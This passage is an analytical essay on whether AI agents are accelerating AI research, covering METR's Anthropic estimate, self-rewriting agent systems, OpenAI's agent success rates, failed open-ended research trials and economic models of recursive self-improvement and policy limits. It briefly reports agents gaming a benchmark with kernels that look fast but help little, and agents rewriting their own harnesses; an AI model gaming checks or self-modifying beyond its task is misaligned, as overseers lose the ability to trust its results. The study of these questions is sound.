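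An estimate of 1.9 that could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 can't show whether the true value is above or below 2. Anthropic's position went from "not yet" to "imminently" within three months, even though METR's calculation from the August figures, 1.97, was if anything slightly higher than its estimate from the index in November. A company has a lot of freedom to decide when it has crossed a threshold that depends on such a small difference. McCandlish promised that in the weeks after METR's report, Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stands relative to the policy.

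## What coding agents achieve in AI research on their own

The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic came from people and AI working together, so it doesn't show how far agents would get alone. That depends heavily on the task. Agents can now improve a program for days without help if another program scores each attempt. When researchers gave agents an open question and asked for a publishable paper, the agents did all the programming but failed to produce one.

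### Agents that rewrite their own code

The harness is the program that runs the model in a coding agent. It determines what text the model receives, which tools the model can use and what happens after an error. An agent can edit the harness like any other code.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out a theoretical version of this idea, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely practical for real software. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that tests each change instead:

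1. The system starts an archive with one simple coding agent.
2. In each round it picks a parent from the archive.
3. The parent edits its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If the new agent works and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive also keeps agents that score below the best so far, because a change that lowers the score now may be a good starting point for a later change. A system that kept only its top agent would lose these starting points.

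The best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. Later agents had improvements such as better file-editing tools and a way to review their own solutions. The language model stayed the same, so the entire gain came from using it better.

That is a large gain, but it also means that the first harness left much of the model's ability unused. Once a harness gets most of the performance out of a model, more rewriting can't add much, and the system had no way to train a better model. The agents also couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, because people had fixed them.

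The tasks measured skill at repairing software, not at research. The rationale is that rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at rewriting itself. This is plausible for the harness, but it is much less clear that the same agent would be better at deciding how to train a model.

Later systems refined the search. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine takes into account how well all of an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools during a task.

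### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a similar search to improve algorithms. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Gemini models then propose changes based on some of the better versions found so far and their scores. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each proposal and uses the good ones as examples for the next round. It can test many proposals because no person has to review them.

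In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the training time by 1%. A 23% speed-up shortens the routine by about 19%, so the routine must have taken up only about 5% of the training time.

Saving one percent of a very large training run is worth a lot of money, and this is a case of Gemini models helping to train later Gemini models. But the discovery made training cheaper without making the trained model more capable. A company would need many such discoveries, in parts of the process that take more time, before its overall pace changed noticeably.

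### A loop that improves a research agent

Unlike the two earlier systems, AIDE² is meant to make an agent better at AI research as such. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Weco AI, a company that develops research agents, describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. The system consists of two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives existing code and a score to improve. It edits the code, runs it, checks the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget. Then it submits one solution. The tasks include training machine-learning models, finding better methods for programming-contest puzzles, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

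The system grades the solutions on data the agent never saw. If *r* is an agent's hidden score on a task and there are *T* tasks, the grade of agent *a* is the average:

g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best one. The rewrite replaces that version only if it gets a higher grade.

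This gives a fairly clean measure of research efficiency. Every version has the same budget, which covers both the language model and the cost of running the code, so a higher grade means more improvement per dollar. But the measure doesn't test whether an agent can tell which score is worth improving, because somebody else has chosen the score.

The main run lasted eight days without human help. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, the system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other runs also made progress, with two and four accepted rewrites.

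The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from one early draft. The final agent divided its effort among five general strategies and regularly restarted the best solution under a different strategy. It also read a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made a typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same budget could pay for more attempts.

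Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat Weco's commercial agent on all four. Some of the largest gains came from improving a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any of the earlier ones. An intermediate version did better than the final one on two benchmarks, so the later rewrites did not help everywhere.

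The agents also cheated less, although the grade did not measure this directly. The test used kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on a chip. An agent's kernel can look fast in isolation but bring little benefit in real training. The share of such kernels fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for Weco's commercial agent. With only 38 cases in the test, the final agent's lead over the commercial one comes to about three kernels.

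The term "recursive self-improvement" overstates what happened in the main run. Weco's commercial agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all the rewrites, while the agent being revised ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash. Each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next, but the improved agent never did the rewriting itself. Both models stayed fixed throughout.

In what they call an ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues put an improved agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with Weco's commercial agent, running each three times. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the commercial one. The improved agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but the runs varied too much to be sure, and they call the result inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive. They therefore have good evidence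 that an agent can improve a research agent, but none yet that the improved agent speeds up the next round of improvement.

The final agent is also hard to understand. One of its new features was a rule for avoiding solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the test runs, the rule had never changed which solution the agent chose. They can't say which of the other parts produce the gains.

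### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

These experiments use tasks that suit automatic scoring. OpenAI has measured how agents perform on the day-to-day tasks its researchers give them, which is a better guide to AI research as companies do it.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

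The direction is an important part of that definition. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent can therefore be useful as an intern without being able to finish a day's work alone.

According to estimates in the November report, the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. This is fast progress, but agents still failed at about two-thirds of the longer tasks in October.

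Success is hard to define exactly here. For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI agent to review past sessions and judge whether each task had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose real outcome the agent could find. The human working times were also estimates.

Leaving out uncertain cases is reasonable, but it probably favours work with a definite result. It is easy to tell whether a training run started, but when a researcher asks an agent which of three ideas looks most promising, there may be no outcome for months. The success rates may therefore be too high for research as a whole, even if each task was judged correctly.

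Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. This could raise or lower the success rate, because people learn which requests agents handle well but also delegate more ambitious tasks as the agents improve.

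In OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work, agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at writing serving code, which makes it harder to claim that code is the easy part of AI research. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives two more figures from the report, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

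The low figures are for software that must fit into a large existing system, where passing a few tests is not enough. Watching a training run is a narrower job, and a person can easily check the agent's report.

We can't conclude that agents are better at research than at coding, though. Monitoring is a small part of research, and OpenAI's researchers rarely let agents decide what to study, so the figures are little evidence of how well agents would make those decisions. Researchers may also make the easy changes to serving code themselves, perhaps without noticing, and give agents the hard ones. The figures do suggest that agents still have a lot to gain from better coding, which would speed up AI research even if their judgement stayed the same.

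Benchmarks can hide this weakness. METR (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on real requests from open-source projects, and its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR then looked for faults that would stop maintainers from accepting the code, such as missing tests, poor documentation or hard-to-read code. It concluded that automatic scoring overestimated what the agent could do. The model is now old, but TechRadar reports, citing OpenAI's November study, that work which appears complete can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

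OpenAI's researchers still value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 researchers, the typical respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents for three months. And 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, as Infobae reports. These choices are hypothetical, and the earlier surveys are a reason to treat such answers with caution. But they show how an agent that fails at half its tasks can be worth having, since a failed attempt wastes little time if the researcher notices quickly and several other agents are running at the same time.

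### Where the ideas come from

The November study also asked researchers to say who came up with the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with every central idea they named. Models had helped implement them.

The answers differed slightly for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated High for self-improvement. Some researchers working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a huge amount of text, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea, but it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited all of their ideas to people.

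These are only recollections, and people may misremember who thought of what during a long conversation or be reluctant to give a program credit for their best work. Even so, it seems significant that the first exceptions came from pretraining, since better pretraining can improve almost everything a model does.

Researchers also complained that the agents lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and produce sloppy work that needs close checking before anyone runs it at a larger scale. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

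### Two unpublished research questions

Testing whether agents have research taste requires letting them choose their own approach and then judging the result, for example by submitting their papers to scientific conferences. Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. A major conference on language research accepted a paper by Intology's system Zochi, which had some human help in preparing the manuscript.

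*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why such successes prove little. Papers are easy to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the one that gets in. Reviewing is also very inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

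For their alternative, which they call a shadow evaluation, they found two groups of researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS but had not yet published them. An agent received the central question of each paper, and the original researchers graded its answer as they would any conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings because they weren't on the web, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

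One question was about the personas language models can take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and credits for renting chips. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for comments.

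Both papers clearly failed, with the persona paper scoring 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The graders objected to poorly chosen data, experiments without a clear reason, and writing so dense that it was hard to see what the agent had found. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

Programming did not hold the agents back. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and checked their results. They solved every technical obstacle except one bug in the harness, which the researchers had to fix. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled those of the original researchers.

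The agents handled those ideas poorly. The persona agent planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. But when a quick test of the first gave some encouraging results, it ignored the other two and settled on its approach after five hours. The second agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded this paper, called that step "a huge leap".

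Neither agent recovered. Each dropped its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, even though AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human graders. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One paper went through ten rounds of review and revision and received a weak rejection each time. Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of the language-model budget unspent.

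A lack of time can't explain why the agents stopped exploring so early or left money unspent, though six days may be too short for anyone to write a good paper. The original researchers had taken months. The researchers who tested the agents also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Other objections are harder to answer. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harder to please than ordinary reviewers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the study, had argued publicly that AI is a "normal technology", though they took some precautions against bias, such as collecting predictions in advance and publishing the reviews. But the scores are low enough that a somewhat kinder grader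 would probably still have rejected both papers.

The result may also go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 is no longer among the strongest models, and OpenAI's figures for longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models and more papers. Their test is probably the best evidence so far that an agent can have all the programming skill a project needs and still do poor research.

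### What an automatic score changes

In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, nine Claude agents easily beat two human researchers at AI research, on a problem that matters for safety. That result looks surprising by comparison, but the problem came with a numerical score, so the agents did not have to judge whether their work was any good.

A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than the weaker model supervising it, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. An agent could try a method and see immediately from the score whether to continue. The shadow evaluations had no comparable score from which an agent could learn that it had abandoned a good idea after a bad test.

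A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that only one idea in 50 works, and that an agent can't tell in advance which. If it tries 200 independent ideas and has a reliable score, the chance of finding at least one that works is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Without a score, an agent would have to pick one of the 200 attempts more or less at random, and its chance of success would still be 2%. A score therefore lets an agent make up for poor judgement with many attempts. Weco's loop succeeded this way, dropping the 92 of its 99 rewrites that brought no improvement.

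*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that successes on such tasks have prompted premature speculation about recursive self-improvement. It points out that real research often involves testing ideas without a clear sign of success and turning back when they fail. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is also for well-specified tasks.

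But much of AI development might be well specified. Speed, cost and benchmark performance, for instance, are easy to measure. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is raising a known score.

A computer can score even pretraining automatically, by measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs By 2027* describes a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thinks this measure is the best guide to AI progress. Pachocki reports that one of OpenAI's models began to answer long-standing mathematical questions in quick succession after an upgrade, and he thinks AI could bring a similar rush of discoveries in pretraining "as soon as 2027".

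If he is right, agents might not need much research taste to make important advances, but they would need to try many ideas. Testing a new training method is far more expensive than testing a small program. Nobody can afford 200 full-size training runs to find one good idea, so somebody would still have to judge which results from small models are worth scaling up. OpenAI attributes the faster improvement in this score during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

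AI reviewers could also provide a score for open-ended research. If they could reliably recognise good research, developers could train agents on their verdicts, much as they now train models on software tests. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations found many of the faults that the human graders found. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected almost anything. One of the outside reviewing tools was too lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

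## Whether each gain makes the next one easier

AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. If it doubles the pace once, progress continues at twice the old speed, whereas in an explosion the pace would keep rising. Better AI raises the pace by doing more research, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, which slows later progress.

### A simple model of the loop

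Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips. Let S be all the research effort that has gone into it so far, and suppose that

A = Sʳ

The exponent r is the number of times A doubles when S doubles once. Suppose also that AI now does all the research, that its effort is proportional to A, and that nobody adds any chips.

To double A, S has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the software has become twice as good in the meantime and supplies effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

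2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings together | Endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | Never finish |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 14.5 years | 53 years | Never finish |

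With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. The total time in years is 1 + 0.891 + 0.891² and so on, which never exceeds about 9.2, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that period. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so AI keeps improving but more and more slowly.

Software efficiency can't keep doubling forever. After 80 doublings, a training run that takes 10²⁴ arithmetic operations today would need less than one. The model with r = 1.2 reaches 80 doublings within ten years, so it must stop being accurate well before then. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect this kind of growth to bend into an S-shaped curve long before it reaches infinity, as it typically does in finite systems. They add that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research.

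The value of r also doesn't determine how fast the loop starts, so a loop that slows down over time can still produce large gains. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings with r = 0.7 would take about four and a half years and make the software about 1,000 times better.

### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past data, collected when people did the research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Taking natural logarithms converts these to growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

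Much of the debate began with two 2025 Forethought reports that Tom Davidson co-wrote. According to Tadepalli, Daniel Eth and Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4, while Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Tadepalli also lists a 2024 estimate by Erdil and colleagues and two from 2025 by Ho and Whitfill. The last column applies the simple model to each central estimate.

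| Estimate | Evidence | r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None given | 1 to 4 | – |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 15% longer |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 28% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 13% shorter |
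| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 4% shorter |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it. At the ends of Davidson and Houlden's range, each doubling would take either almost three times as long as the last or about 40% less time. We can't tell from these estimates whether the loop would speed up or slow down. The estimates may also be too high, because the companies were buying many more chips while they hired. Dividing only by the number of researchers credits them with any progress that came from the extra chips.

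Tadepalli, who works at the research centre GovAI, also objects that the simple model treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. He doubts that any number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

He therefore replaces r with two quantities, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion. Efficiency returns measure how fast AI reduces the compute it needs for research tasks it can already do. Capability returns measure how fast it takes over the tasks that still need people. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow the research down. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks, so the number of automated researchers doesn't grow.

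His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. He drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and in 49% of them both were above 1. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are noisy and come from the past. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, so he considers it the more likely bottleneck. Existing estimates also disagree most about efficiency, by about a factor of ten.

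The capability estimate seems less secure than he suggests. It uses METR's time horizons and assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the work left to people. But some short tasks are hard for AI. An experienced researcher may need only a few minutes to see that one bad test is no reason to drop an idea, yet the agents in the shadow evaluations got this kind of decision wrong. If judgement is the last thing to be automated, capability could be the bottleneck after all.

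### Whether more labour can replace experiments

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips that experiments need. Many sceptics think the limited supply of chips would stop an intelligence explosion, because a million automated researchers would still have to share the same hardware.

How much a fixed number of chips limits research depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how well extra research labour can replace experiments. With more time to think, researchers can design each test better, skip unpromising ones, or test on small models instead of large ones. If σ is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for the fixed number of chips, but if it is below 1, the chips limit research however much labour there is.

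In the standard formula, research output from K chips and L units of labour, given equal weight, is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose K stays at 1 while labour grows:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the output | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | Unlimited |

With ten times the labour, the first two rows match the two speed-up formulas for a project that is half coding. The difference between the rows is modest at tenfold labour but becomes very large if AI multiplies research labour by hundreds.

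*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu (2025), applies this to the loop. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, chips cap the research effort, and an explosion is possible only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a fixed team of human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that condition implausible.

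Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies respond by shifting their spending heavily towards chips, that suggests chips and people can replace each other. Interpreting the data this way, they got a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

But the largest models also grew, so an experiment at close to full size needed more and more computing power. Whitfill and Wu's second version counts such experiments instead of chips. The price of one experiment rose faster than salaries, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with labour. The estimated σ in this version was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from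 zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and many of the salaries are estimates. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training. In the second version, this means that the number of full-size experiments never changes, even though that number is one of the two things they wanted to compare.

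The answer probably depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Companies learn a lot from small models, which favours the first version, but some improvements work only at scale. AI could also change how much σ matters by making these predictions better than people do, because the same chips would then yield more useful experiments. We can't tell from past data how far this would go, because people made all the predictions.

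Automated researchers need chips too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the total is fixed, running more agents leaves fewer chips for experiments.

### A threshold and a delay

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by the researcher Mikhail Burtsev (2026) of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, treats the loop rather like an epidemic. An infection spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. Burtsev defines a similar reproduction number for gains in AI research:

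R = χa / h

Here, a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of this benefit that reaches the next model after testing, review and training, and h is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small extra gain leads to a larger one in the next round if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

In the basic version of the model, more money, chips or staff can make progress faster without changing R, because they speed up both the gains and the exhaustion of easy ideas. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that the threshold has been crossed. Crossing it could also go unnoticed, because growth just above the threshold is so slow that it looks like ordinary acceleration.

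The model also includes a delay, τ, before a gain feeds back through a better successor. This limits the loop's speed, because an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however much research a company does. With R at 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it would grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. A company could raise that limit only by shortening the cycle or increasing R.

Adding a delay to the simple model also makes the effort available during a cycle depend on the software that existed before it, so each cycle produces only a finite amount of progress. With r above 1, growth would still be faster than exponential, but it would never become infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, August 2026) describes this kind of growth as important and neglected, and concludes that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models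 suggest.

Burtsev expects R to fall again as researchers approach the limits of a given approach, until somebody finds a new one. In his simulations, feedback can speed up progress a great deal before then. Without feedback, human-level AI arrives in 24 years and superintelligence 72 years later. With the strongest feedback he tried, human-level AI arrives in four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later. Even feedback that stays below the threshold throughout brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

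He chose these settings to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured a, χ or h, so the dates aren't forecasts. The last result is still useful because it doesn't depend on crossing the threshold. Even if the loop can't sustain itself, it may have a large effect.

Two companies can also exceed the threshold together when neither would alone. Suppose each has an R of 0.8 from its own work, and each gain at one also produces a gain 0.3 times as large at the other, through publications, tools or departing staff. Their combined R is 1.1. An outside study of only one company could miss the gains that pass between them.

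### How far the loop falls short

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), uses data to assess the strength of the self-improvement loop. It examines how much more research people get done when models improve, rather than assuming that AI supplies research effort in proportion to its quality.

They measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index and take r to be 1, since efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. In their data, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the next doubling to take no longer, those 4.5 points also have to double research output, which is about 15% more research per point.

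The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later said Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. At 9%, doubling the software's efficiency raises research output by only about half, and each doubling takes around 35% longer than the last, much as in the r = 0.7 case.

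Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is sensitive to its inputs. They cite one estimate of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, instead of threefold. With that number, r would be about 2, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the loop would already sustain itself if staff really were four times as productive. They also think the gain per point is rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

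Naam's estimate of a five- to tenfold shortfall is more pessimistic than the 1.7-fold shortfall implied by 9% against 15%. Much of this difference could come from how far one trusts the staff survey. If AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, Cunningham and colleagues' formula would also give a shortfall of about five- to tenfold. Redwood Research's guess for Anthropic, 1.55, is within the 1.3 to 1.6 range.

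Even a loop that passes the test may not keep going. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts, because AI helps with some parts of the work more than others. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. After that, progress depends on parts that AI may not be improving, such as the model's basic design. They also think acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check than in AI's wider usefulness.

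### Whether the doubled pace changes the answer

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed came out after all of these papers. But a faster pace alone doesn't mean that the loop sustains itself. Suppose r is 0.7 and AI suddenly doubles the amount of research. Progress doubles in speed at first, then slows as ideas get harder to find. For the first few months, this would look the same as the start of an explosion.

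We can put METR's result into Cunningham and colleagues' formula, though only roughly. If AI alone made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, and better algorithms had produced a little under half of the earlier progress, then algorithmic progress would have had to become about 2.5 times as fast. Over 16 points, this is about 6% per point. The figure would be higher if some of the extra research effort is duplicated, and lower if Anthropic's newest models have gained more than 16 points. It is still well below 15%, so METR's result doesn't change Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion.

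But an average could hide a steep recent rise. In the Slack polls, the self-reported productivity of Anthropic's staff doubled within a few months. If the newer model was less than about 4.5 points better, that doubling would pass the threshold. The polls are weak evidence, but they measure the quantity that matters most here, so a careful version would be valuable.

METR found no major bottleneck in computing power, algorithms or data for the next 12 months, which counts somewhat against the compute objection. But Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in this conclusion. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR found that labour was replacing experiments or only that Anthropic was still getting enough new chips. The second finding would reveal little about a self-improvement loop with fixed hardware.

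Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. That assumes the loop will keep strengthening, which we can't confirm from these estimates. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic emphasises METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But he also relays METR's view that the pace could rise further by default.

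Forecasters may still have been too cautious. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 survey that asked how likely it was that growth in effective computing power would become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong track records. METR's measure is different, but a doubling at one leading company within 15 months makes those estimates look low.

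The best test would be to hold staff and chips constant and see whether progress keeps accelerating, but no company is likely to do that on purpose. If companies published how much computing power they use for agents and how much for experiments, outsiders could adjust for the growth in both. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend running models for their own research.

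### What this means for restricting code

AI coding adds research labour but not chips. Faster programs get more out of existing chips, as AlphaEvolve's did for Gemini, but only up to the limits of the hardware. The value of restricting AI coding therefore depends mainly on σ and r.

If σ is well below 1, AI coding can increase research output only to a limited extent. In the example with σ = 0.5, unlimited labour only doubles output, so a complete ban on AI coding could at most undo that doubling. Limits on chips, like those in MIRI's proposed agreement, would do more because they restrict the scarce input. Better algorithms might also weaken such limits more slowly than MIRI fears. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that efficiency in the first stage of training has improved only 1.5-fold a year for small models, compared with 2.5-fold at the frontier. The hundredfold fall in training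 compute that would let developers escape MIRI's monitoring would take about 11 years at the slower rate and five at the faster one, compared with about four at the threefold rate that MIRI cites.

If σ and r are both above 1, labour drives the loop, and a restriction on automated research could determine whether there is an explosion. A rule that covered only code would slow the loop but not stop it, because AI could still help choose experiments and interpret the results. If σ is above 1 but r is below 1, AI research speeds up for a while and then slows, and a restriction mainly delays the gains.

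Burtsev's model gives a reason to favour rules about how companies use AI over rules about how much they spend. Mandatory human review lowers χ, the share of each gain that reaches the next model. If a/h is 2 and χ falls from 0.6 to 0.45, R drops from 1.2 to 0.9. A modest rule could therefore make a large difference near the threshold, but would do little far above it. Most estimates of r are close enough to 1 that such a rule might matter a lot, but they are too uncertain to be sure that it would.

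A rule limited to AI research would also leave a slower loop unrestricted. Companies earn more money from better models, including from ordinary programming, and spend it on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even without better algorithms. It depends on power supplies, construction and local consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

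## Whether a model can be built without coding ability, and at what cost

The rule "Don't teach it to code" in Tegmark's 2023 list would, unlike limits on chips or on automated research, leave AI systems unable to program. A developer who took it literally could leave code out of a model's initial training text, skip coding in later training, remove the skill from a finished model, or give the model no way to run code. No one seems to have published an attempt to build a frontier model without coding ability. The existing experiments use much smaller models, and the most thorough ones remove knowledge of biology or medicine rather than coding ability.

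### Leaving code out of the training text

Pretraining does not train a model to write code if the text contains none. Developers can remove code from the text with a filter, a program that identifies and drops unwanted documents.

For *To Code, or Not to Code* (2025, first released in August 2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. To get text without code, they removed everything from GitHub and from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers. They trained six of the smaller models on equal amounts of data, with the share of code ranging from 0% to 100%. The model trained without code scored zero on programming tests, and scores rose steadily with the share of code.

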